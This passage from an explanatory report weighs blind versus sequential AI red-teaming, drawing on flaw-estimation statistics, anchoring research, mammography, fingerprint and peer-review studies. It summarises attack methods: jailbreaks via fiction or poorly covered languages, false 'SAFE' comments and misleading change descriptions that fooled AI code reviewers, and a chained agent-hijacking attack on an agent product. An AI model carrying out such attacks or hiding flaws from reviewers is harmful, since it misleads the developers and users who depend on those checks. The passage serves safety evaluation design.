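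Adding inspectors makes the estimates more accurate, and some estimators need fewer inspectors than others. *Investigation of the Effect of the Number of Inspectors* compared estimators on inspection data and found that sample coverage estimators needed the fewest inspectors to be accurate. *Estimating the number of undetected software errors via the correlated capture–recapture model* (Chun, 2006) drops the assumption of independence and builds the correlations between inspectors into the calculation. Its model outperformed the traditional ones in a numerical analysis. Two red teams would not be enough to estimate these correlations, because their results consist of only three numbers (n1, n2 and m), and a small overlap could mean either many flaws or teams that look in different places. The experimenters at Lucent dropped capture-recapture because their inspectors often found entirely different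 defects.

The AI code reviews by Galea Curmi and Wilde allow a more recent check of the method. The two GLM-5.3 runs each found about 121 flaws, about 82 of them shared, so the Lincoln-Petersen estimate of the total is about 179, or 19 more than the two runs found between them. All 48 runs together found 265, so the estimate is too low by about a third or more. Two runs of one model are probably a bad case for the method, since the same flaws tend to be easy for both to find.

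### How often security researchers find the same flaw

In software security, researchers who don't know about each other's work sometimes report the same vulnerability. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) examined more than 2,600 vulnerabilities, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that at least two separate parties had reported 12.7 per cent of them. The rate was 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser, 14 per cent for Firefox and 21.9 per cent for the Android operating system.

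These figures correct an earlier version of the paper, which gave a rate of 15 to 20 per cent within a year. Herr and Schneier (2017) explained in *What You See Is What You Get* that they had relied on the "duplicate" labels in Chrome's bug database. Many of those duplicates came from Google's automated testing system, and others were repeat reports from the same person. Herr and colleagues then checked the Chrome duplicates by hand. Even the corrected figures probably miss some rediscoveries, because few people report a bug that is already public.

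Ablon (2017), a researcher at the RAND Corporation, studied zero-days, which are vulnerabilities unknown to the software's maker. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* draws on 207 exploits (working attacks on a vulnerability) from a private research group, covering 2002 to 2016. The rate at which other people independently found and published the group's vulnerabilities was 0.87 per cent over 90 days, 5.7 per cent over a year and 40 per cent over the whole 14 years. Jason Healey of Columbia University objected that the rate leaves out vulnerabilities that other governments and criminals had found and kept secret (The Intercept, 2017). In presentation slides, Ablon notes that comparing several private collections would be ideal.

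Neither study allows an estimate of how many vulnerabilities are left, because people repair old flaws and add new ones over the years. Both do show that a small overlap is hard to interpret. Ablon suggests that collision rates may be low because vulnerabilities are plentiful or because they are hard to find. A developer whose two red teams share almost no findings faces much the same two possibilities.

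Collisions also happen at Pwn2Own, a contest in which researchers attack widely used products for prize money. Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026 Day Three Results and Master of Pwn* (2026) lists 47 unique zero-days over three days, and an attack on Red Hat Linux that used two bugs, one of them already known. Spider's Web's *Windows i Edge dziurawe jak ser. Upokorzyli Microsoft* (2026) reports that several researchers at the same contest attacked AI tools through flaws that others had already used, and that one still earned $17,750 for a repeated flaw in LiteLLM, a tool for connecting software to language models. The total of 47 counts only unique flaws, so it doesn't give a collision rate. Repeats also earn less, so contestants, unlike a blind red team, have a reason to avoid obvious flaws.

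AI tools may be changing duplicate rates. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) cites Google figures showing that monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. There seems to be no published duplicate rate for the same period. If more researchers search with the same few models, they will probably find the same flaws more often. Estimates based on overlap would then fall even if the software had as many flaws as before.

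### What counts as one flaw in a language model

Two reports of a software bug usually point to the same lines of code, and one repair removes the bug from both. But Briand and colleagues still needed two people to merge the inspectors' lists, because one defect could show up in several places and inspectors described it differently. Findings about a language model are much harder to match, because an endless number of prompts can expose the same weakness and there is no line of code to point to.

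Suppose one team gets forbidden instructions by asking for a scene in a novel, and another gets them by asking in a language that the model's safety training barely covered. These could be two flaws, or one flaw in how the model recognizes dangerous requests. The developer could fix the model against one method and see whether the other still works, but new training or a new filter may also block prompts that have little to do with the original flaw.

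The estimate depends heavily on what the adjudicator counts as the same flaw. If every prompt counts as a separate flaw, the teams will share almost none and the estimate will be very large, whereas if only broad types of harm count, the teams will share almost all of them and nothing will seem to be left to find. Smaller errors also change the estimate. In the forty-flaw example, an adjudicator who recognized only 6 of the 13 shared flaws would get an estimate of 54, and one who wrongly matched two extra pairs would get 22.

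Researchers have not agreed on what to count as one finding. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) reports "unique validated vulnerabilities" per unit of time, but measures coverage by how many of six threat categories the attacks reach. An evaluator would have to choose between counting vulnerabilities and counting categories before calculating the overlap between teams. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) notes that the field has no consensus on the scope, structure or assessment criteria of red teaming in general.

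Human red teamers probably also don't find all weaknesses equally hard to discover, as the estimate assumes. *STAR* (2024), a paper on making red teaming more systematic, warns that people with open-ended instructions tend to look for familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. Blind teams that do this will find many of the same weaknesses, so the estimate of what remains will be too low.

No one appears to have published a use of capture-recapture in AI red teaming, though a developer may have tried it privately. The method can't produce an estimate when the teams find nothing, as with OpenAI's four unnamed testers of GPT-6 Astra, because the formula becomes zero divided by zero.

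*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives a way to calculate how much a clean result should change the odds that a model is dangerous. The method doesn't count flaws, so it avoids the problem of matching them between teams. If an attempt succeeds with probability q1 against a dangerous model and q0 against an acceptable one, n independent failures multiply the odds that the model is dangerous by ((1 − q1) / (1 − q0))^n. If no team could break an acceptable model, four failures by teams that each had a 10 per cent chance of breaking a dangerous one would cut the odds by only about a third. If each team's chance were 50 per cent, the odds would fall to a sixteenth of their earlier value.

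The formula works only if the attempts are independent, which favours blind teams. The developer also needs a rough estimate of q1, which it could get by planting flaws in a test version of the model and counting how many the teams find. Software engineers have planted bugs for a similar purpose since the 1970s, but Briand and colleagues cite the objection that planted bugs are much easier to find than natural ones. If this is also true of flaws planted in models, a developer who relied on them would overestimate q1 and be too reassured by a clean result.

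## How knowing an earlier verdict changes a later judgement

The estimate of undiscovered flaws and the calculation for clean results both assume that teams do not influence each other. In the sequential version of the invented campaign, the firm reads that the institute rated the safeguards "adequate after repairs" before forming its own view. That verdict can pull the firm's rating towards it through anchoring, which happens even when the earlier verdict carries no information. The firm can also sensibly treat the verdict as evidence, since the institute is competent and tested the same model. Anchoring makes a reviewer's judgement worse, while deferring for good reason may improve it. Even then, the developer learns less than it would from two separate opinions.

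### Anchors that carry no information

Tversky and Kahneman (1974) demonstrated anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* with a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. Participants said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, and then estimated it. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among people who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in front of them and adjust it too little.

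Experts are also influenced by numbers they see before making a judgement. Englich, Mussweiler and Strack (2006), in *Playing Dice With Criminal Sentences*, gave German legal professionals a shoplifting case and had them roll a pair of dice, loaded to total 3 or 9, before choosing a sentence. The average sentence was about eight months among those who rolled 9 and about five months among those who rolled 3.

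Rating the severity of a jailbreak resembles sentencing, because the rater weighs agreed facts on a scale with no measurable right answer. If a report is already marked "medium severity", the next rater has a starting point. But the dice experiment on shoplifting sentences can't show how large the effect would be. A dice roll is no evidence about a shoplifting case, whereas an earlier team's rating usually is some evidence about a model, so a later team may be right to move towards it.

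### When a third team should ignore its own tests

Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* that sensible people who act in turn can all end up copying the first few. Their argument also applies to red teams. As an invented example, suppose an AI model's safeguards are equally likely to be adequate or inadequate, and each team's own tests give the right answer 70 per cent of the time. Each team sees the earlier verdicts but not the test results behind them, and reports whichever answer is more likely given everything it knows. If the evidence is exactly balanced, it goes with its own tests.

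The institute reports what its tests indicate. If the firm's tests agree, it gives the same verdict. If they disagree, the two sets of evidence balance and the firm goes with its own tests. A reader can therefore infer each team's test results from its verdict.

Now suppose that both say "adequate" and the lab's tests point to "inadequate". Each test result changes the odds by a factor of 0.7 / 0.3, or 7/3. The two favourable verdicts make the odds 49 to 9 that the safeguards are adequate, and the lab's own result lowers them to 7 to 3, or a 70 per cent chance. The lab should therefore report "adequate" against its own evidence. A fourth team can work out that the lab would have said "adequate" whatever it found, so it learns nothing from the lab's verdict. It is in the same position as the lab and also reports "adequate" whatever it finds, as does every later team, in what is called an information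 cascade.

The lab has made no mistake, but the developer never learns what the lab's tests showed. Three "adequate" verdicts in sequence justify 84 per cent confidence, compared with 93 per cent for three from blind teams, because the third verdict in the sequence adds no information. The table shows how often the last verdict in a sequence would be wrong, compared with a majority vote among blind teams.

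| Teams | Last verdict in a sequence is wrong | Majority of blind verdicts is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 3 | 22% | 22% |
| 5 | 18% | 16% |
| 9 | 16% | 10% |

With three teams, sequential and blind parallel review have the same error rate, since the lab in effect takes a majority vote itself. But in sequential review the developer can't see a two-to-one split, which would be a reason to look again. In a longer sequence the final verdict is also worse than under blind review, because later teams add no new evidence, so the error rate never falls below about 15.5 per cent.

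The cascade happens only if teams pass on verdicts without the evidence. If the lab received the other teams' full results and published its own, no evidence would be lost. The cascade also requires the lab's evidence to be fairly weak. The lab should overrule two favourable verdicts if its own tests are right more than about 84 per cent of the time, and a jailbreak that works whenever anyone tries it is much stronger evidence than that. Bikhchandani and colleagues also stress that a little new public information can end a cascade. The risk is greatest for ambiguous results, such as an attack that works one time in fifty, or bad behaviour that the model may have shown only because it suspected a simulation.

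Real reviewers may do worse than those in the model. A fourth team that does not realize the lab was deferring might treat three verdicts of "adequate" as the results of three separate tests.

### Second readers in English breast screening

The largest body of evidence on blind and informed second opinions comes from breast screening. In England, two readers (radiologists or other trained staff) examine each woman's breast X-rays, and each decides whether to recall her for further tests. If they disagree, a third reader or a group settles the case. The screening software can show the second reader only the word "Entered" in place of the first reader's decision.

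*Optimising breast cancer screening reading* (Cooper, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2021) compared blind and informed second readers using the records of 1,119,191 women at 43 centres. The second reader was blind for 34.2 per cent of the women. The first two rows of the table are estimates from a statistical model for women at their first screen.

| | Second reader blind | Second reader informed |
|---|---|---|
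| Second reader recalls a woman whom the first reader recalled | 69.8% | 74.7% |
| Second reader recalls a woman whom the first reader did not | 2.33% | 2.32% |
| Women recalled after any disagreement was settled | 3.96% | 4.16% |
| Recalled women who had cancer | 22.1% | 20.6% |
| Women in whom screening detected cancer | 0.88% | 0.86% |

Blind second readers disagreed with about 30 in 100 recalls, while those who knew the first reader's decision disagreed with about 25. Most of those who agreed with a recall would have done so anyway, but knowing the decision removed roughly one disagreement in six. Those lost disagreements matter because, at most centres, a woman whom both readers recall goes straight to further tests without a third opinion. This would explain why informed reading led to slightly more recalls, and why a smaller share of them turned out to be cancer.

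It was unclear whether blinding second readers affected how many cancers were found. In the statistical model, blinding multiplied the odds of detection by 1.029, but the plausible range, from 0.970 to 1.089, includes no effect. When Cooper and colleagues also counted cancers that appeared within three years of a screen, screening had caught 82.4 per cent of cancers with blind second readers and 82.6 per cent with informed ones.

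The study was observational, and most centres mainly used one method. The second reader was rarely or never blinded at 23 centres and nearly always blinded at 14, while 6 centres mixed the two methods. First readers also recalled fewer women when the second reader was blind (5.09 per cent against 5.35), even though they made their decisions before the second reader did. Either the centres differed in other ways, or first readers behaved differently when they knew that a colleague would see their decision. Cooper and colleagues adjusted for centre, reader and the woman's age, and found similar results among the 179,573 women at the six mixed centres, which makes a real effect more likely but does not prove it.

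Knowing that the first reader had decided not to recall a woman had no visible influence on the second reader, perhaps because first readers passed about 95 per cent of women and the second reader already expected a normal result. A red team that expects to find something may react more strongly to learning that an earlier team found nothing.

### Dutch readers and senior colleagues

A study of a Dutch programme, described by Cooper and colleagues, had different results. The programme recalled a woman if either reader wanted it, with no arbitration. Screening caught 83 per cent of cancers when the second reader was blind and 76 per cent when not. Interval cancers, which appear between one screen and the next, were also less common with blind reading, at 1.5 per thousand women compared with 2.1.

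A second reader who copies a recall changes nothing under this rule, because the woman will be called back anyway. Blinding can only have caught more cancers if second readers recalled more women whom the first reader had passed. So the first reader's all-clear probably influenced Dutch second readers, unless the two groups differed in some other way. This contradicts the English result, and an average of the two would be misleading.

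Blind reading also led to more recalls (3.3 per cent instead of 2.9) and more biopsies of healthy women. Benign biopsies guided by ultrasound rose from 1.4 to 2.6 per thousand screens, and those guided by X-ray from 4.7 to 5.9. A developer that used blind teams and acted on every alarm from any of them should likewise expect to find more real flaws and get more false alarms.

In earlier Dutch practice, second readers of mammograms could see the first reader's opinion but tried not to look at it before deciding. Duijm, Louwman and colleagues (2009), in *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening*, acknowledged that some second readers may have known the first opinion and that this could have affected the study's results. A red team that can open an earlier report on a shared drive but has agreed not to is in much the same position.

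Who gave the earlier verdict also seems to matter. de Vries, Staff and colleagues (2023), in *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening*, studied 83,265 sets of mammograms from north-east Scotland, where second readers began blind but could choose to see the first opinion. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues more experienced than themselves and less often with less experienced ones. The researchers could not tell which second readers had looked at the first opinion. They found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but results varied widely among pairs who had read few cases together, so the study could have missed a modest link.

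If the same holds for red teams, the order of review matters. A small firm that reviews a model after a national institute would be more likely to agree with the institute than the institute would be to agree with the firm if the order were reversed.

### The Mayfield fingerprint

Fingerprint examiners ask a colleague to verify a match, which is closer to confirming a reported flaw than to searching for new ones. After bombs on Madrid commuter trains killed more than 190 people in March 2004, Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators. A search of the FBI's database listed Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon, among the candidates. An FBI examiner declared a match, and a second examiner and a supervisor agreed. The FBI arrested Mayfield in May. A court-appointed expert also confirmed the match, on the same day that Spanish police announced that the print belonged to another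 man.

When an FBI examiner wrongly matched a blurred fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, everyone who confirmed the match knew the examiner had already declared it, so four verdicts were little better evidence than one. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the US Justice Department's inspector general traced the original mistake to an unusual resemblance between the prints and to backwards reasoning, in which the examiner used features of Mayfield's clear print to find supposed features in the blurred one. Under the FBI's verification procedure, which the review also examined, the second examiner knew the first one's conclusion. Stacey (2004), an FBI official who reported on the bureau's own inquiry, concluded that nobody really expected the later examiners to disagree with a respected supervisor in such a prominent case. The FBI later introduced blind verification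 for some cases.

However, people who know an earlier verdict do not always agree with it. The Spanish police knew about the FBI's match and told the FBI in April that they did not accept it. They belonged to a different organisation, so disagreeing did not mean contradicting a colleague.

Dror, Charlton and Péron (2006) tested directly how an earlier verdict influences examiners, in *Contextual Information Renders Experts Vulnerable to Making Erroneous Identifications*. They showed each of five experienced examiners a pair of fingerprints that the examiner had declared a match years before, but said that it was the pair from the Mayfield error. Three examiners now said that the prints did not match, one could not decide, and one stood by the match. Five people are too few to estimate how common this is, but four of them departed from their own earlier verdicts on the same images.

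In *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011) measured which errors independent checks would catch. They gave 169 examiners about 100 pairs of prints each from a pool of 744. Examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1 per cent of comparisons between prints from different people, and wrongly ruled one out in 7.5 per cent of comparisons between prints from the same person. No two examiners made the same false match, so a second independent examination would have caught all of them. It would also have caught most of the wrong exclusions.

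The participants knew they were in a study and did not face the pressure of a terrorism case. The study had no informed verifiers, so it shows how much blind checking can catch but not how much better it is than the usual kind. The false matches were also rare, isolated slips. If two red teams share a blind spot, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, a second independent review will catch less.

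### Reviewers who learn of a rejection

Randomised trials of scientific peer review avoid the problem of differences between screening centres. In *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 133 novice reviewers, mostly students at leading American universities, each reviewed one of 19 machine-learning papers. About half saw a note on the first page that a similar conference had already rejected the paper. They scored papers 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than the other reviewers did (plausible range 0.24 to 1.30), and were no less confident in their scores.

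The researchers call this a bias, but part of it could be sensible deference, because a rejected paper probably is weaker than average. However, an unlucky rejection then counts twice. A red team's harsh rating would also count twice if a later team lowered its own rating in response and the developer combined the two as separate opinions. The study covered only novices, and its researchers warn against applying the result to senior reviewers.

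*ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) reports that more than half of the machine-learning researchers who said they avoid conferences that publish all reviews mentioned this bias. A few said that they had substantially revised a rejected paper, only to receive word-for-word copies of the old reviews. These accounts come from rejected authors, who aren't neutral, but a red team under time pressure could also copy an earlier report instead of testing the new version of a model.

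Experts also change scores they have already given. In an experiment described in Times Higher Education's *Reviewers change their mind after hearing from 'peers'*, reviewers of real grant applications rated a proposal and then saw random ratings presented as other experts'. They changed their own rating 47.1 per cent of the time, while a control group that saw no other ratings made no changes. Stelmakh and colleagues report in *Prior and Prejudice* that all but one of about 185 changes were towards the random ratings. They add that grant reviewers usually have to reach a consensus, so some may have wanted to reduce disagreement without believing they had been wrong.

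*When Do Experts Listen to Other Experts* reports two further field experiments, in which 369 evaluators scored 97 research projects. Evaluators lowered their scores more after seeing harsher ones than they raised them after seeing more favourable ones. If AI red teams behave the same way, an early verdict of "serious problem" would influence later reviewers more than an early "no serious problem found".

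Ibuka and Nakajima (2026), in *Physicians’ Responses to Other Physicians’ Online Drug Reviews*, tried to distinguish learning from conformity. Doctors in an online community rated drugs, and those who saw reference ratings from other doctors converged strongly on them. A reviewer who is only learning should move part of the way towards the reference, depending on how much it adds to what they know, while one who wants to fit in will try to match it. If sequential red teams gave nearly identical severity ratings, a developer could not tell whether the later teams had learned from the earlier ones or conformed to them.

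### Two trials that found no effect

Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020), in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*, tested whether the first person to speak sways a group. They used 1,544 borderline papers at ICML 2020, a large machine-learning conference. They asked the most favourable reviewer to open the discussion for about half the papers, and the most critical reviewer to open it for the rest. The requests changed who spoke first. On a six-point scale, the opening reviewers' initial scores averaged 4.03 in the first group and 2.76 in the second.

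The conference accepted 21 per cent of the papers that a favourable reviewer introduced and 25 per cent of the others. If the opening opinion had swayed the other reviewers, the first figure should have been higher, and the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.122). Reviewers' scores moved closer together during the discussion, but by about the same amount for both sets of papers.

The trial is consistent with the rejection experiment because its reviewers had all written their own reviews and could read each other's before anyone spoke. It tested the order of speaking, which made little or no difference once everyone had recorded an opinion. A sequential red team usually hasn't recorded an opinion when it receives an earlier verdict.

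The other trial tested whether people hold on to their own first scores. Liu, Jecmen and colleagues (2024), in *Testing for reviewer anchoring in peer review*, gave 108 researchers a fake paper with an animated chart of its main result. Half of them saw only the animation's first frame, which made the result look much weaker. After these reviewers submitted their scores, the experimenter blamed a technical fault, showed them the working chart and let them revise.

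Reviewers who saw the frozen chart first gave an average overall score of 5.52 out of ten, then raised it to 5.91 after seeing the working chart. The control group, who saw the working chart from the start, gave 6.04. Scores for the paper's evidence rose from 1.91 to 2.39 on a four-point scale, against 2.35 in the control group. Neither comparison between revised and control scores showed significant anchoring. *Testing for Reviewer Anchoring in the Conference Rebuttal Process* (Liu, 2023) reports that the preregistered test, which compared average overall scores, also showed no significant anchoring (p = 0.35). The published paper used a different test because the points on a review scale may not be evenly spaced.

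The study used only one paper, and scores varied more than the researchers had expected, so it could have missed a small effect. Among the few reviewers with low confidence, revised scores stayed somewhat below the control group's, but with 13 people in each group, that may be chance. The result is still encouraging for a team that must revise its rating after a repair, since reviewers adjusted about as much as they should when the new evidence was clear. The study did not test how reviewers respond to someone else's verdict, and its reviewers had no reputation to protect by standing firm.

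### AI reviewers told that code is safe

Researchers have begun to test whether an earlier verdict also sways AI models that review code. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on how such models treat reports from automated code checkers, summarises several experiments. In one, Shahriar and colleagues added notes to functions from PrimeVul, a collection of vulnerable and harmless code. Some notes said who had written the function, and others said that an automated analysis had marked it "SAFE" or "VULNERABLE". The notes swayed all eight models they tested, mainly by changing how willing a model was to flag code. They had less effect on how well it told vulnerable code from harmless code.

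In an invented example, a model normally flags 80 of 100 vulnerable functions and 20 of 100 harmless ones. It flags 65 and 10 after reading an earlier verdict of "SAFE", and 90 and 35 after reading "VULNERABLE". By the usual statistical measure, the model distinguishes the two kinds of code about equally well in all three cases, but the amount of evidence it needs before flagging a function changes. Breast screening may work the same way. In England, readers who knew the earlier verdict recalled more women without clearly finding more cancer, while blind readers in the Netherlands raised more alarms, both true and false. If an earlier verdict mostly changes how readily a reviewer raises an alarm, the harm it does depends on whether missed flaws or false alarms are worse, and for severe misuse of a frontier model, missed flaws usually are.

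An attacker can exploit this effect. Alexopoulos and colleagues wrote misleading descriptions for proposed code changes and, after repeated refinement, hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from AI review systems in commercial use. Blunt claims sometimes backfired because the model treated them as suspicious. Another experiment, ALIBI, put false safety claims in code comments, including invented reports from checking tools. Removing the comments protected the model better than telling it to distrust them. This result favours blinding a reviewer over warning it about bias.

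Thornton, however, found that adversarial comments had no significant effect on frontier models in a test of 100 samples. A test of that size could miss a modest effect, but stronger models may also be better at ignoring unsupported claims. The studies also used different kinds of claims, and a comment from a programmer under review deserves less trust than a report from an independent checker.

There appears to be no published experiment in which an AI reviewer or a human red team was told that another team had already judged a frontier model safe.

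### Severity ratings, sign-offs and searches

Severity ratings most resemble scores in peer review. In both cases, people weigh known facts on a short scale, and no later event reliably proves them right or wrong. A shift like the one in the rejection trial would be less than one point on a ten-point scale, but it could move a borderline jailbreak across the threshold at which a developer must fix it before release. Unlike reviewers of papers, raters of jailbreaks can run the attack again and see how much help the model gives. The more a rating depends on such results, the less an earlier rating can influence it.

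Sign-offs are closer to second readings of mammograms, because the reviewer decides yes or no on incomplete evidence and a dissent triggers another look. But English screening readers examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year, and the programme later learns which women had cancer. A red team signs off only a handful of models and may never learn that it was wrong, so it has less reason to trust its own judgement over an earlier one. A developer could also run many campaigns without noticing a shift of five percentage points.

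Confirming a reported flaw is much like verifying a fingerprint, because in both cases the person checking starts with a specific claim. In the Mayfield case, several fingerprint checks repeated one mistake. Similarly, an adjudicator who knows that a respected team has reported a severe jailbreak may accept a weak demonstration of it. Running the attack before reading the team's rating would reduce this risk with little extra work.

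None of these studies closely resembles a search for new flaws. A mammogram reader sees the whole image, whereas a red team chooses where to look and when to stop, so an earlier verdict of "adequate" could lead it to spend fewer hours searching without changing how it judges what it finds. Red teams may also have a motive that second readers lack, because finding a flaw that a rival missed is good for their reputation. A team that gets a model to produce dangerous instructions also doesn't need an earlier verdict to know that the safeguards failed.

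## How earlier findings change where a later team looks and what it can do

A later team can do more with an earlier team's finding than with its verdict. It can skip the reported flaw, test whether a repair has fixed it, or build a longer attack on it, but the team may also search less widely for new flaws.

### One visible comment in a code review

Programmers reviewing code can usually read earlier reviewers' comments. Spadini, Çalikli and Bacchelli (2020), in *Primers or Reminders?*, tested whether this distracts them. The 85 developers in the study each reviewed one of two short code changes, both of which contained three planted bugs, two of one type and one of another. About half of the developers saw a comment, supposedly from an earlier reviewer, that pointed out one of the two similar bugs.

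In the first change, the comment was about a missing value that would crash the program. Reviewers seldom look for this type of bug because they assume other code has already checked the value. In the second change, the comment was about a common type of bug, a mistake in handling an unusual case.

| Bug left to find | Found by reviewers who saw the comment | Found by reviewers who did not |
|---|---|---|
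| First change, same (unusual) type as in the comment | 13 of 21 | 2 of 17 |
| First change, different type | 14 of 21 | 14 of 17 |
| Second change, same (common) type as in the comment | 10 of 22 | 8 of 25 |
| Second change, different type | 13 of 22 | 16 of 25 |

The comment about the unusual type helped a great deal, and the other differences could easily be due to chance. Spadini and colleagues concluded that comments remind reviewers of bugs they would otherwise overlook and do not distract them from others. The developers were open to suggestion in a separate test. They watched words containing the letter T flash on a screen, and about 70 per cent then showed the expected bias when they judged how common the letter is.

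With groups this small, the experiment could have missed a real loss. In the first change, 67 per cent of reviewers who saw the comment found the bug of the other type, compared with 82 per cent of those who didn't. The reviewers had a single comment and a short piece of code they could read in full. A red team may inherit dozens of findings and can't try every possible prompt, so those findings could narrow its search more.

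If the result carries over, unusual findings are the most valuable to pass on. A report that a filter misses requests split across several files might prompt a later team to try the same trick on other filters. A report of another role-play jailbreak would probably help little, since the team would have tried role-play anyway.

### How much narrowing a later team can afford

The forty-flaw example can show how much narrowing would cancel the benefit of an earlier report. The first team finds 18 flaws and leaves 4 easy and 18 hard ones. A blind second team adds 5.0 on average, of which 3.2 are easy and 1.8 hard. A team that has read the report and skips what is on it gets two tries at each remaining flaw. It misses an easy flaw twice with probability 0.2², or 0.04, so it finds 3.84 of the 4 easy ones. If h is its chance of finding a hard flaw on each try, it adds

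3.84 + 18 × (1 − (1 − h)²)

This equals 5.0 when h is about 0.033. Inheriting the report therefore helps unless it cuts the team's chance of finding a hard flaw from 0.10 to about 0.03 or less per try. The calculation assumes the chance of finding an easy flaw stays at 0.8.

| Second team | New hard flaws | All new flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Blind, one try at 0.10 | 1.8 | 5.0 |
| Has read the report, two tries at 0.15 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
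| Has read the report, two tries at 0.10 | 3.4 | 7.3 |
| Has read the report, two tries at 0.05 | 1.8 | 5.6 |
| Has read the report, two tries at 0.033 | 1.2 | 5.0 |
| Has read the report, two tries at 0.02 | 0.7 | 4.6 |

At the break-even point for total flaws found, the informed team finds more easy flaws than the blind team but fewer hard ones. If only hard flaws matter, the break-even chance rises to about 0.05, so halving the team's chance cancels the benefit. The benefit also depends on the team spending the time it saves on searching. If it gets 1.8 tries per flaw, the break-even chance is about 0.04, and if it gets only one, any narrowing leaves it worse off than a blind team.

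A report can also raise a later team's chance of finding a hard flaw, as the comment about the unusual bug did. If it raised the chance per try from 0.10 to 0.15, the two teams would find 26.8 flaws in total, the same number that four blind teams would find.

The code-review experiment gives a rough idea of how large the real effect might be. In the first change, seeing the comment multiplied the odds of finding the bug of the other type by 0.43. The same reduction would lower a 0.10 chance to about 0.046, and the informed team would still add 5.4 flaws, slightly more than the blind team. But the plausible range for the multiplier is 0.09 to 2.00, and below about 0.3 the informed team would add fewer flaws than the blind one, so the experiment can't rule out a harmful amount of narrowing.

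### Eighty-eight inspections at Lucent

The closest controlled test of the two designs took place in an ordinary software project at Lucent Technologies, where developers were writing a compiler (a program that translates code into a form a machine can run) for a telephone switching system. Over 18 months, they inspected 88 pieces of new code, each about 300 lines long, with reviewers drawn mainly from a pool of 11 experienced developers (Porter, Siy and colleagues, 1997, *An Experiment to Assess the Cost-Benefits of Code Inspections*).

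For each piece of code, the researchers randomly chose how many reviewers a team would have and whether one or two teams would inspect it. When there were two teams, the researchers also randomly chose whether the second team would wait until the code's author had repaired the defects found by the first, or both teams would inspect the same unrepaired code in parallel. No reviewer served on both teams.

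| Reviewers per team | One team | Two teams in parallel | Two teams with repair in between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 18 | 5 |
| 2 | 26 | 15 | 4 |
| 4 | 13 | none | none |

Porter and colleagues expected sequential code inspections, with repairs between them, to take longer and find more defects than parallel ones. They measured defects found per thousand lines because nobody knew how many defects the code contained. One-person teams found no more with repairs between inspections than without. Two-person teams seemed to do better with repairs, but the researchers had tried this only early in the project, when the code had more defects to find, and parallel inspections from the same period did just as well.

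Repair between inspections lengthened the wait for two-person teams. Their median wait from the request for an inspection to the end of the last meeting was 20 working days, compared with 10 for the other arrangements. One-person teams showed no such delay. Reviewers and authors did not spend significantly more hours on the sequential inspections, but authors felt they were doing twice as much work and had to schedule repairs they would normally have saved for quiet periods. In early 1995, after discussing the results with the project's managers, Porter and colleagues stopped both kinds of sequential inspection.

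Porter and colleagues had run only nine inspections by then, and they asked readers to treat the results with "considerable caution". They also noted that all the results came from one project, in one programming language, at one company. Four inspections are too few to estimate the delay reliably, but its size surprised them and they thought it deserved further study.

They also investigated why repair had not helped. Repairing defects saves the second team from finding them again, which matters only if the teams would otherwise find many of the same ones. At Lucent, the two parallel teams found almost entirely different defects, so repair could save hardly any repeated work. But blind teams share most of their findings in the forty-flaw example, as did the two GLM-5.3 runs in the study by Galea Curmi and Wilde. Teams that overlap this much would gain more from working in sequence than Lucent's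 did. A developer could use the overlap in a previous blind campaign to judge how much its own teams would gain.

The experiment varied only whether the author repaired the code, so it can't show what a second team would gain or lose from reading the first team's findings. Repairs to code also usually have more limited effects than repairs to a model.

### Weaknesses that matter only together

Sharing findings can also let a later team do something that separate teams could not. In July 2025, CAISI, the US government's testing body, examined ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's product for carrying out tasks on a computer. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two security vulnerabilities that at first seemed useless because of other protections. They then combined these with an agent hijacking attack, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's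 instructions. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker take over the computer session and impersonate the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

CAISI's team included experts in both computer security and AI agents, so it could find both the software vulnerabilities and a way to hijack the agent. In a blind parallel campaign, a security firm might find the vulnerabilities while another team finds the hijack, and each might rate its own discovery as minor.

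Suppose a serious attack needs two weaknesses, and each team has a 0.4 chance of finding each one. A single team finds both with probability 0.16. With two blind teams, at least one team finds both with probability 0.29. If the second team inherits the first team's list, it ends up knowing both with probability 0.64 × 0.64, or 0.41. An adjudicator who merges two blind reports has the same chance of seeing both weaknesses, but would have to notice that they can be combined and find someone to test the combination.

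The later team benefits only if the list includes findings that looked harmless or worked only partly. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes an automated system, built by government testers, that refined a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, meaning a single method that works for many different harmful requests. A developer that shared only severe findings would have left out the weak jailbreak.

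In both cases the testers built on their own work, so neither shows how well one team can use another's findings. A written report may leave out details that the original testers would remember.

### Testing a repair, and testing it again

A blind team can't deliberately check a repair, because it doesn't know what the developer has repaired. If it comes across the same weakness, only the developer can tell that the repair has failed. A team that checks a repair needs the original attack and has to try variations on it, since the repair may block only the wording in the report.

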